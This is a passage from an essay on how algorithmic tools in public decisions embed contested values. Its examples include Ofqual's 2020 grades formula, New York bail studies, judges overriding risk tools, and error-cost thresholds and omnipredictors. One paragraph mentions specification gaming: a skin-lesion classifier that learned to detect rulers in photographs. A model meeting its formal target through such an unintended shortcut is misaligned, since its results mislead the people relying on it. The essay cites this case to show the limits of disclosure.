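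Ofqual then consulted the public on its own aims, which included giving pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, protecting them from systematic disadvantage and using a method that was easy to explain. Of those who responded, 89% agreed with the aims. Ofqual expected them to conflict at times. Support was lower for three more specific proposals, ranging from 45% to 64%. The proposal to put more weight on statistics than on teachers' grades got 54%, and that weighting did much to determine who lost out. Sunstein describes the same pattern in legislation, where people accept a principle and then disagree about what it means in practice. Many people rejected the balance Ofqual struck between its aims when they saw the resulting grades.

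### Whether vagueness is worth protecting

Coyle accepts that openness about objectives might eventually be good for democracy, but expects it to be uncomfortable. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which Sunstein wrote with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, is more optimistic. It argues that explicit objectives make discrimination easier to detect. An employer who turns someone down can hide the reason, or may not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the label and the training data, then change one detail of an application and see whether the score changes. The discovery of racial bias in health-care software supports this argument, though few investigators get such access.

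This argument is strongest where people already agree on what is wrong. The law forbids employers from rejecting people because of their race, so better evidence helps enforce a settled rule. Better evidence doesn't help a hospital decide whether its programme should save money or treat the sickest patients, and stating the objective clearly could make disagreement over it worse.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, questions whether a decision can avoid such commitments. Johnson's argument rests partly on inductive risk, the risk that a conclusion drawn from limited evidence is wrong. Evidence never makes a prediction certain, so someone has to decide how much certainty is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Software that detects people can be wrong a quarter of the time if it is used to switch on office lights, but it has to be nearly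 perfect in a self-driving car.

One defence is that the software only reports a probability and leaves the decision to someone else. COMPAS, for instance, gives a judge a score but doesn't refuse bail itself. Johnson cites the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 answer that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting that figure as right, and that accepting a wrong figure can also do harm. Some philosophers reply that having a degree of confidence isn't accepting anything. Johnson leaves this dispute open, because most programs in use go on to classify people.

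Values can also enter through choices that look technical, such as a preference for simple models. Johnson gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, whose recommended dose was the same for men and women because the trials ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have.

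If Johnson is right, a decision reflects values even when its aim is unstated. A caseworker who investigates every family above a 20% risk is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a needless visit, perhaps without having thought about it. But an office with a vague policy may have no single way of weighing these errors. If half its caseworkers investigate above 20% and half above 50%, the second group is treating the two errors as equally bad, and a family's treatment depends on which caseworker handles its case. A single automated threshold would end that inequality, but the two groups could no longer work under the same policy while weighing the errors differently.

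### How much disclosure can reveal

An article from Cambridge's Bennett School (2020) recommends that public bodies state and justify a model's objective function and relative errors. Nyrup (2022) argues in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* that disclosing designers' reasons reveals only some of the values built into a system. Nyrup calls a design choice value-laden if a reasonable alternative would have had different effects on things people care about, even if the designer never thought about values.

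A record of the designers' reasons works well for choices they made knowingly, such as measuring a good employee by sales figures. It works less well for biased labels, because a designer who doesn't know about the bias can't disclose it. It works least well for specification gaming, in which a system meets its formal target in a way its designers didn't intend. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler, a pattern that no statement of the designers' aims would have mentioned.

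Nyrup therefore distinguishes disclosing the reasons behind a choice from disclosing its likely effects. Ofqual's rule for small classes had a sound statistical reason, but nobody could tell from that reason which schools would benefit. Results by type of school are more informative about this. Effects, however, can be disclosed only if somebody has noticed or predicted them.

Even a trade-off that is explicit in a model may not be the one people disagree about. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a formal trade-off between accuracy and fairness need not correspond directly to a conflict between social values. For example, if a model gets worse at predicting arrests when its developers equalise its treatment of two groups, public safety hasn't necessarily suffered, because arrests also depend on where the police look.

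### One official is enough

Developers need a specified objective to train a system, but one official can supply it without anyone else's agreement. For the school grades, a minister set the main constraint under a statutory power, Ofqual chose the formula, and the exam boards applied it.

Disagreement mattered only after results day, when it became clear that the grades "did not command public confidence", as Noden and colleagues put it. Pupils were unusually well placed to object because more than 270,000 of them had taken A levels, they all got their results on the same day, and they could compare the grade from the formula with their teachers' judgement. A defendant or a benefit claimant seldom has any of these advantages, so a system can keep running on an objective that many of the people it affects would reject if they knew what it was.

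This weakens the argument that specifying an objective exposes a conflict. A developer has to put the objective into the code, but the public may never see it, and an official who does see it may not recognise that choosing an error measure is a political choice. Coyle and Weller are right that machine learning requires somebody to be precise, but that precision leads to public debate only if the objective is made public and people can understand it.

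### Copying past decisions

Developers can also avoid stating a policy aim by training a model to predict what officials decided. The label is then the decision itself, such as the sentence a judge passed, instead of an outcome such as reoffending, so nobody has to state the purpose of sentencing.

People have used a similar method without machine learning. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, on why the federal Sentencing Commission had relied on history instead of working out a rationale for its guidelines. Breyer said "we couldn't", because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubted this rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare the list with their friends' lists.

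A model that copies past decisions inherits the values and prejudices behind them. Nyrup warns that if managers label CVs by their own judgement of who works well in a team, the labels could easily reproduce social biases. Such a model also inherits trends in the decisions. Roberts and Pina-Sánchez, in an essay on British sentencing policy, say that the guidelines largely reproduce what judges already did and therefore do nothing about sentence inflation or prison overcrowding. A model trained on the same judges' sentences would have the same weakness.

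The grades formula had a similar effect, though it copied schools' past exam results rather than official decisions. Ofqual expected the relationship between schools' results and their pupils' backgrounds to stay much the same, and took this as a reason to think the formula would not widen existing gaps. But relying on past results could hold down the grade of an outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record.

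When past officials disagreed, their records don't determine how a model should copy them, so someone still has to choose. Suppose that, for one kind of burglary, half the judges gave two years because they hoped to rehabilitate the burglar, and half gave six because they thought the crime deserved it. A model trained to minimise squared error will recommend four years, which none of them thought right. Or suppose that 60% of judges jailed such burglars and 40% did not. A model that follows the most common decision will recommend jail for all of them. Jailing a random 60% would preserve the overall rate but leave each person's liberty to chance.

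Developers must also decide whose decisions the model should copy and from which years. The model can copy only the reasons that left some trace in its data. If judges were lenient towards defendants who showed remorse in court, but the files don't mention remorse, the model will recommend the same sentence for remorseful and unremorseful defendants in otherwise identical cases.

So imitation does have an objective, fidelity to past practice. People can test a copy for fidelity without agreeing on what sentencing is for, and this may be enough if they only want to speed up a process they already accept. But they can't call the result an improvement just because it matches past practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* makes a related argument against comparing computers only with existing practice and not with an ideal. It argues that one can't know whether a change is an improvement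 without knowing what it is supposed to move towards.

Johnson points out that the choice is harder in an unjust society. A program that relies on that society's patterns will reproduce its injustices, but without those patterns it will predict badly. Deciding whether to use them is a value judgement, and an agency makes it even if it only asks for a model that does what its staff have always done.

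## Comparisons that hold whatever the aims are worth

People who disagree about what a policy is for can still agree that one way of running it is better than another. Suppose a court's judges want to jail few people before trial and have few defendants miss their court dates, but disagree about how much each aim matters. The table gives invented results for four policies, per 1,000 defendants.

| Policy | People in jail before trial | Defendants who miss court |
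|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 300 | 100 |
| A | 300 | 80 |
| B | 200 | 100 |
| C | 150 | 130 |

Policies A and B both dominate current practice, meaning that each is at least as good on every disputed aim and better on at least one. Anyone who cares about both aims should prefer either policy to what the court does now, however bad they think a missed court date is. Neither A nor B dominates the other. Policy C doesn't dominate current practice, because it keeps 150 more people out of jail but leads to 30 more missed court dates. It is an improvement only for someone who would accept one more missed date to spare five people jail.

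The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the general case for partial rankings like this one in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argues that people can compare imperfect societies without agreeing on what a perfectly just one would look like. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare the heights of two others. People who hold competing principles can act on the comparisons where all their principles agree and leave the other options unranked. This answers the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing what it is supposed to move towards. A court can know that policy B is better than current practice without knowing the ideal number of people to jail.

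Sen's argument doesn't guarantee that any real policy will dominate another, and a court might find that all its options look like C. Researchers have checked for dominance in New York City's bail hearings.

### Bail in New York City

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can also set bail, a sum of money the defendant must put up to go free. In most places judges consider both whether the defendant will come back to court and whether they will commit a new crime. New York was one of a handful of states whose law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, which in practice means failing to appear in court. People could object to that rule, but it settled which outcome to predict.

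*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares the city's judges with a machine-learning model. The working-paper version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports data on 758,027 defendants whom the police arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and whose cases required a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The model predicted failure to appear from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The researchers did not give it the defendant's race.

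The judges' decisions often didn't match the model's risk rankings. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released then missed court. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because they may have known how high the risk was and thought that jail was worse.

The comparison is harder because the records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the model would jail someone whom a judge released, researchers can look up whether that person missed court. If it would release someone whom a judge jailed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened, and the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the files.

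Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so cases are assigned almost at random among judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and those judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, all of the additional defendants it jailed would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of them did.

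The stricter group's extra jailings reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. The researchers took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and simulated jailing the riskiest first. This achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 2.8% of defendants instead of 6.6%. Jailing the full 6.6% would have reduced failures to appear by 20.1%. For both results, the researchers did not have to guess how people jailed by the lenient judges would have behaved, because the simulation only adds jailings. They did assume that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting risks missing from the files, and they present evidence for this.

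### Same jailing rate or same crime rate

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a bigger change, in which every release decision followed the model's ranking. This meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated their behaviour from released defendants with similar records. According to the published version, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" is misleading here, because in the New York figures it means failure to appear in court.

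For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264, and about 112 of those they released missed court. If the model jailed the same number, about 84 would miss court. If it kept missed appearances at the judges' level, it would jail about 153 people. These are real counterparts of policies A and B. The working paper notes that they illustrate the gains "without imposing any preferences on how to trade off crime and jail." Someone who thinks jail does terrible harm and someone who hardly minds it can both accept that each policy improves on the judges' decisions. They would need a cost ratio to choose between the two policies, since one has 28 fewer missed appearances and the other has 111 fewer people in jail.

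No court tried either policy. The simulations assume that the model makes every decision, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such a model only to advise judges. The estimates for jailed defendants could also be wrong if judges had good reasons that the files don't record, although the researchers got broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about those reasons. The judges already had recommendations from a six-item checklist, which covered things like whether the defendant had a phone and a local address.

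The gains were smaller in data on 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large urban counties, where the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. There, the model could reduce crime by 18.8% at the same release rate or jail 24.5% fewer people at the same crime rate.

### Race, violence and omitted payoffs

A policy that does better on two aims can still do worse on a third. Judges may care about racial equality, and they may care more about murder than about missed court dates, even where the law tells them to consider only flight. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model only on failure to appear, but found that following its ranking also reduced new arrests of every kind, including arrests for murder, rape and robbery. A model trained on violent crime instead could reduce those three offences by 57.3% without jailing more people. They also found that a suitably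 designed version could reduce crime, jailing and the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail at the same time, though other versions might not.

The researchers made these checks to avoid what they call omitted payoff bias, the error of calling a decision better because it improves on one aim while others go unmeasured. More accurate predictions don't prevent it. Suppose a decision serves two aims, to which someone attaches the positive weights w₁ and w₂, and a new policy changes performance on them by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The change in total value is

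w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂

Researchers who measure only the first aim can show that Δ₁ is positive, but they can't rule out a negative total because they haven't measured Δ₂. If they measure both changes and neither is negative, the total can't be negative for any choice of weights. People who disagree about the weights can therefore still agree that a policy that dominates another is better.

A model can predict reoffending for sentencing from much the same records as for bail. But judges also pass sentences to deter other people and to punish the offender, and they may take remorse into account. Court data don't measure any of this. Suppose software recommended sentences that reduced reoffending without increasing the number of people in prison. It might recommend long terms for young people who commit minor thefts, because the young reoffend more, and short terms for older people who commit serious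 assaults. A believer in retribution would consider these sentences worse, even though they reduced reoffending.

Kleinberg and colleagues write that it would be "foolish" to conclude that they could improve sentencing just because they had predicted reoffending. They chose to study bail because the aims that a prediction leaves out there are few and specific enough to check. They don't rule out risk tools in sentencing or parole, but they deny that accurate prediction alone shows that decision-makers are doing badly.

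### Whether any values could justify a judge's choices

A judge who releases someone the model rates as risky may be making a mistake, but may also have information the model lacks, or care more about liberty. To investigate this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which defendants judges would release. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release gave much better results than the judges' actual decisions. The judges' departures from their usual pattern, perhaps due to mood or a defendant's appearance, seem to have been mostly noise. A model that copies past decisions can therefore do better than the people it copies, though the researchers could tell this only because they had an outcome to compare the decisions with.

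The economist Ashesh Rambachan objects that the main comparison, by pooling all the judges, assumes that they have the same values and the same kind of private information, and that their values don't vary with the type of defendant. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Rambachan sets out a test that examines one judge at a time and relaxes these assumptions. It checks whether any payoff function in a broad class, combined with any private information, could make that judge's choices the best available. If no such combination could, Rambachan concludes that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes. The class includes the payoff function of every judge who dislikes both jailing people who would have come to court and releasing people who don't, however the judge weighs the two errors.

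An earlier draft with the same title, Rambachan (2022), explains why such a test is possible. A judge with a payoff function of this kind releases people whose risk is below some threshold τ and jails those above it. The level of τ depends on the judge's values. If the judge's predictions are accurate, the proportion who miss court in any group of released defendants can't be higher than τ. The proportion who would have missed court in any group of jailed defendants can't be lower than τ. So

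rate in any released group ≤ τ ≤ rate in any jailed group

Private information affects whom the judge releases or jails, but both inequalities must still hold. If some released group has a higher rate than some jailed group, no value of τ satisfies both, and the judge has ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

Nobody can observe how often jailed defendants would have missed court, but a more lenient judge's cases can give an upper limit. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants with short criminal records, jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 9 miss court. A lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants, jails 10 and releases 90, of whom 15 miss court. Even if all 10 whom the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total would be at most 25 in 100. The same limit applies to the strict judge's similar defendants. Since 9 of those released missed court, at most 16 of the 40 in jail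 would have done so, or 40%. Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with long records, and half of them miss court. Releasing this group makes sense only if τ is at least 50%, but jailing the 40 with short records makes sense only if τ is at most 40%.

This reasoning works only if the judge uses the same threshold for people with long and short records. Rambachan therefore has to assume that some facts about defendants affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without it, a judge could have a different threshold for every type of defendant, and some set of values would fit almost any pattern of decisions.

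The assumption could be wrong. Suppose a judge hates to jail parents of young children, and these parents often miss court because they have no childcare. The judge will release some high-risk parents while jailing lower-risk people without children. The test could count this as a mistake even though the judge understands the risks. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, acknowledge that family circumstances missing from the records could distort the test's results, so they ran it under several assumptions about which characteristics might affect a judge's values.

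They used the New York records for the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, 243,118 in total. The table shows how many of these judges failed the test, after correcting for the failures that running many tests produces by chance.

| What may affect how the judge weighs the errors | Judges who fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

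Rambachan's main finding, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, therefore means at least five of the 25 busiest judges do. In principle, letting judges' values depend on more things should make their choices easier to justify, so the 32% in the last row probably arises because that version groups defendants differently.

The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Their worst violations all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig ran the test only on decisions about the defendants in between, every judge passed.

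The result also depends on what the researchers assume judges are trying to prevent. When they combined missed court dates and new arrests into a single outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they treated missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes that a judge might weigh differently, at least 20% failed, as before. So some judges who look mistaken under one fixed objective may have a different objective.

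### Correcting some decisions or replacing the judge

Rambachan simulated two ways of using an algorithm with the judges who had failed the test. In both, Rambachan measured social welfare as a weighted average of the detention rate and the rate at which released defendants failed to appear. Because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, Rambachan compared the worst results consistent with the data.

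In one simulation, the algorithm took over only the decisions where the judges made systematic mistakes, which were those about the safest and riskiest defendants. Under the weights Rambachan considered, this was never worse than what the judges did and sometimes better, and it improved worst-case welfare by up to 20%. In the other simulation, the algorithm replaced the judge in every case. The outcome then depended on the weights, and under some of them worst-case welfare fell by up to 25%. Rambachan and Ludwig likewise found that full replacement brought no improvement, or did harm, when they gave a needless detention a weight between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale.

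One explanation for the difference is that judges have useful information, which the algorithm lacks, about defendants in the middle of the range. The judges passed the test for those defendants, so overruling them there may lose information without correcting any mistake. At the extremes, the judges who failed the test had ranked people wrongly under every payoff function it allowed. Members of a court who disagree about the harm of jail therefore all have a reason to correct those decisions, but they may not all have a reason to replace the judge.

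These results also come from simulations, and the data end in 2013. In 2019, New York changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether the same mistakes continued.

### When judges overrule the software

In practice, judges can ignore a tool's recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive lawyers' organisation, looked at Kentucky, which had made risk assessment mandatory. Had judges there followed the tool in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that judges differed widely in how often they followed a recommendation to release. Fifteen per cent of judges did so less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time.

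Some of these departures could be improvements. To find out, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk tool. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overrules the tool only to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. Judges who are better or worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct will do correspondingly better or worse. Like the New York comparison, this one holds one aim fixed, so nobody has to weigh it against the other.

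The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by overruling the algorithm at random, and 90% did worse than the algorithm. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar demographics, politics and experience to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

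In one respect this is better evidence than a simulation of New York, because the judges had a working tool in front of them and still did worse on average when they departed from it. But it also depends on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, and on the researchers having identified the judges' objective correctly. The researchers have some grounds for confidence about the objective, because the law there limits judges to the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only violent crime, or weighted offences by their social cost. Even so, RAND found that judges often depart from a tool because they weigh criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool does. Those judges may be predicting badly, or they may believe that people facing grave charges belong in jail.

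A recommendation can also change how many people judges release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may protect judges from blame if a release goes wrong. If so, introducing a tool could both lower the jailing rate and increase missed court dates. The court would then have something like policy C instead of A or B, and people who disagree about the harm of jail could disagree about whether the tool had helped.

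### Unmeasured aims and disputed interventions

Even in bail, researchers measure only some of what people care about. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that jail affects defendants' families and reduces defendants' chances of employment later, but a jailing rate counts every person equally. If a new ranking jailed the same number of people but more of them had jobs or small children to look after, it could do more harm overall while appearing to dominate the old one. People also care about fair treatment, which is hard to quantify. Lazar, for example, demands that defendants be able to see the reasons for a decision and answer them.

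Better totals can still leave some people worse off. If the jailing rate stays the same but the ranking of defendants changes, some people go to jail whom a judge would have released. Such a defendant can accept that fewer people now miss court and still object to being jailed.

Comparing policies by dominance also means taking the intervention for granted. Someone who believes that the state should never jail people for what they might do will object to policy A as much as to current practice. They may think policy B is less bad because it jails fewer people, but still oppose it if they expect the software to make pretrial detention look more scientific and so make it harder to abolish.

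The simulations also considered only whom to jail and whom to release. Text reminders could dominate current practice too, but a model that only ranks defendants for jail can't show whether they would.

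## When the dispute is about how bad each error is

When no option dominates the others, the choice between them depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a child-welfare hotline has 1,000 reports, each about a different child, and 100 of the children will come to serious harm unless somebody investigates. Under rule A, staff investigate 200 reports and reach 60 of those children, so they miss 40 and investigate 140 families unnecessarily. Under rule B, they investigate 60 reports and reach 35 of the children, so they miss 65 and investigate 25 families unnecessarily. People can accept all these figures and still disagree about which rule is better.

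### Turning error costs into a threshold

The earlier formula for the threshold, 1/(1 + k), used only the cost ratio k. It can also be written with the two costs separate. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless investigation, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, here a child whom nobody reaches in time. Then k is c_FN/c_FP, and the threshold is

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Someone who considers a missed child nine times as bad as a needless visit should investigate whenever the risk is above 10%.

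The threshold also gives a way to score a whole rule. Since (1 − t) × c_FP equals t × c_FN, a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. Net benefit counts the true positives (TP), which are the cases a rule flags correctly, and subtracts the false positives (FP) converted at that rate. With n cases in total,

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.12, each needless visit counts for about 0.136 of a child reached. Rule A's net benefit is then 60 − 140 × 0.136, or about 41 children per 1,000 reports. The table gives the net benefit for other thresholds and for two simpler policies.

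| Threshold | Investigate everyone | Rule A | Rule B | Investigate no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | −22.7 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −500 | −33.3 | 18.3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −2,000 | −266.7 | −23.3 | 0 |

The best policy changes where the threshold equals the share of extra investigations that reach a child in danger. Rule A investigates 140 more reports than rule B and reaches 25 more children, about 18% of the extra reports, so anyone with a threshold below 18% will think those visits worthwhile. Investigating everyone adds 800 visits to rule A and reaches 40 more children, or 5%. Of the reports that rule B investigates, 58% involve a child in danger. So investigating everyone is best below a threshold of 5%, rule A from there to about 18%, rule B from there to about 58%, and investigating no one above that.

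Developers who never choose a cost ratio usually still end up using one. If they judge rules by accuracy, the share of cases a rule gets right, they treat the two errors as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of one half. Rule B has an accuracy of 91%, investigating no one has 90%, and rule A has 82%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences by the measures they reported. At two of the conferences, including FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability, accuracy was the most common measure and appeared in more than half of the papers that the analysis covered.

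When the number of investigations is fixed, people can compare models without agreeing on how bad each error is. If the hotline can investigate exactly 200 reports, a model that finds more endangered children among its 200 also makes fewer needless visits, so it is better however the two errors are weighed. But people who disagree about how bad the errors are will also disagree about whether the hotline should have staff for 200 investigations or for 60.

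### Showing the result for every cost ratio

Doctors often can't decide in advance how bad each error is, because the same prediction of heart disease might lead to a daily pill or to an operation, and patients differ in how much they dislike treatment. One answer is the decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. The model is worth using at the thresholds where its curve is higher than both. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares decision curves with similar methods from computer science.

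With such a chart, people can agree on a rule even if they disagree about the exact threshold. If everyone at the hotline has a threshold between 0.06 and 0.17, they will all choose rule A, even though someone at 0.06 thinks a missed child is about 16 times as bad as a needless visit and someone at 0.17 thinks it is about five times as bad. They need to keep arguing only if their thresholds fall on opposite sides of a point where the best policy changes, such as 0.05 or 0.18.

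Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks there gave the judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk tool described earlier, only in cases with an even case number. In about 1,890 first arrests, having the scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. The researchers also estimated when following the tool's recommendations would be best, and found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime or missed court date is much worse than needlessly jailing someone. Readers who weigh those harms differently can therefore reach different conclusions about whether to follow the tool.

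A decision curve is easy to misread if the model isn't calibrated. In a calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. If the true figure is 35%, a user who sets the threshold at 20% is weighing the two kinds of error differently than they intended. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could achieve if its probabilities were corrected.

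They also warn against averaging net benefit over different thresholds. Net benefit counts a true positive as 1 at every threshold, while a related chart, the Brier curve, keeps the sum of the weights on false positives and false negatives constant. Both give the same best model at any one threshold, but an average over many thresholds depends on which of these scales the analyst used.

The range of thresholds also matters. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues propose a version that covers only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. Restricting the range in this way changes which of the hotline's two rules is better. If the two error costs always add up to 1, rule A's average cost per 1,000 reports is 90 across all thresholds, and rule B's is 45. Between 5% and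 20%, rule A's average is 52.5 and rule B's is 60. People would therefore have to agree at least on which thresholds are reasonable.

### Training a model before anyone sets the costs

Decision curves compare existing models, but error costs can also affect how developers should train a model. Suppose a defendant's risk of missing court is the share of past hearings they missed. A court with a threshold of 50% can use a score equal to hearings missed minus hearings attended, and flag anyone above zero. A court with a threshold of 20% can't use that score with a lower cut-off. A defendant who missed one hearing and attended three and a defendant who missed none and attended two both score −2, but their risks are 25% and zero, so the court should flag only the first. It needs a different score, equal to four times the hearings missed, minus the hearings attended.

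This is a version of an example from Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*. They propose training a single model, an omnipredictor, that people can later adapt to their own loss function without going back to the data. If a model gave everyone's true probability, this would be easy, because the best action follows from the probability and the costs. But developers can't in general learn true probabilities from a limited set of past cases, so Gopalan and colleagues aim for something weaker. Let p(x) be the prediction for a person with record x, and let y be the outcome. For each loss function ℓ, let k_ℓ be the rule that picks the best action if the prediction is true. The model is an omnipredictor for a class of loss functions if, for every ℓ in the class,

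E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

E means the average over the population, the minimum is over a chosen set of rival models h, and ε is a small allowance for error. For any loss function in the class, the adapted predictions do almost as well as the best rival that a developer could have trained for that loss function. Gopalan and colleagues prove this is possible for a broad class of loss functions, including every fixed pair of penalties for false positives and false negatives.

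Their method uses multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of people as well as overall. A later paper, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025), explains why conditions of this sort work. If the real outcomes were replaced with simulated ones drawn from the predictions, a person with a 20% prediction would have the outcome one time in five. The predictions would be true in that simulated world, so acting on them would be the best choice. If every relevant loss is nearly the same in the simulated and real worlds, then acting on the predictions must be nearly the best choice in the real world too.

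Leaving open how bad each error is used to require far more data. Under one earlier method, the number of training cases grew in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the allowed error, compared with 1/ε² for a model with a single loss function. Halving ε therefore took about 1,000 times as many cases instead of four times as many. Okoroafor and colleagues found that a weaker form of calibration is sufficient, which brought the requirement close to that of a single loss function.

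*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to subgroups. An intensive-care doctor and an insurer's actuary, for example, might apply different loss functions to different groups of patients. The allowance for error increases as groups get smaller, in proportion to one over the square root of the group's share of the population. For a group that is 1% of the population, it is ten times as large as for the whole population. This matters in public decisions because small minorities often have the most reason to worry about errors.

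One model can serve only so many loss functions. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study a forecaster who has to predict cases one at a time and can't assume that future cases will resemble past ones. They prove that no such forecaster can do well on every loss function that rewards honest probabilities, even when compared with only two simple rival predictors. The difficulty comes from loss functions that jump at some threshold, which is the kind a fixed cost ratio produces. But a forecaster can still do well on any finite list of them, such as one for each whole-percent threshold from 1% to 99%, and no agency is likely to need finer distinctions.

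An omnipredictor is attractive to a public body because the people who build the model don't have to decide how bad each error is. A ministry could commission the model and let parliament decide how much weight each error gets. Parliament could then change the weights after an election without paying for a new model.

### Everyone still has to accept the same label

Decision curves and omnipredictors both assume that everyone accepts the same target variable. Each formula above contains a single outcome y, and the loss functions differ only in how much they penalize errors in predicting y. If the hotline's label is "another report about the same child", some people will object that another report is not the same as harm. Changing the cost ratio cannot resolve that objection, just as it could not have fixed the health-care software that predicted spending instead of illness.

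These methods also usually treat an error as equally bad no matter who suffers it. If a court thinks jailing a parent of small children is worse than jailing someone who lives alone, it needs a different threshold for each.

Before anyone can choose a threshold and act on a prediction, somebody has to decide how bad each error is, or at least set a range. The three main ways to do this are asking officials, surveying the public, and inferring the answer from past policy.

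### Asking officials

The criminologist Richard Berk and his colleagues have built forecasting models for criminal justice agencies and let each agency decide how to weigh the errors. One of their studies, on homicide by people on probation or parole, shows why this is necessary. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) reports that a conventional statistical model missed 99.7% of those who went on to kill or try to kill someone. Such crimes are so rare that hardly anyone's risk is above 50%, so a model that treats missing a dangerous person and flagging a harmless one as equally bad will predict that almost nobody is dangerous.

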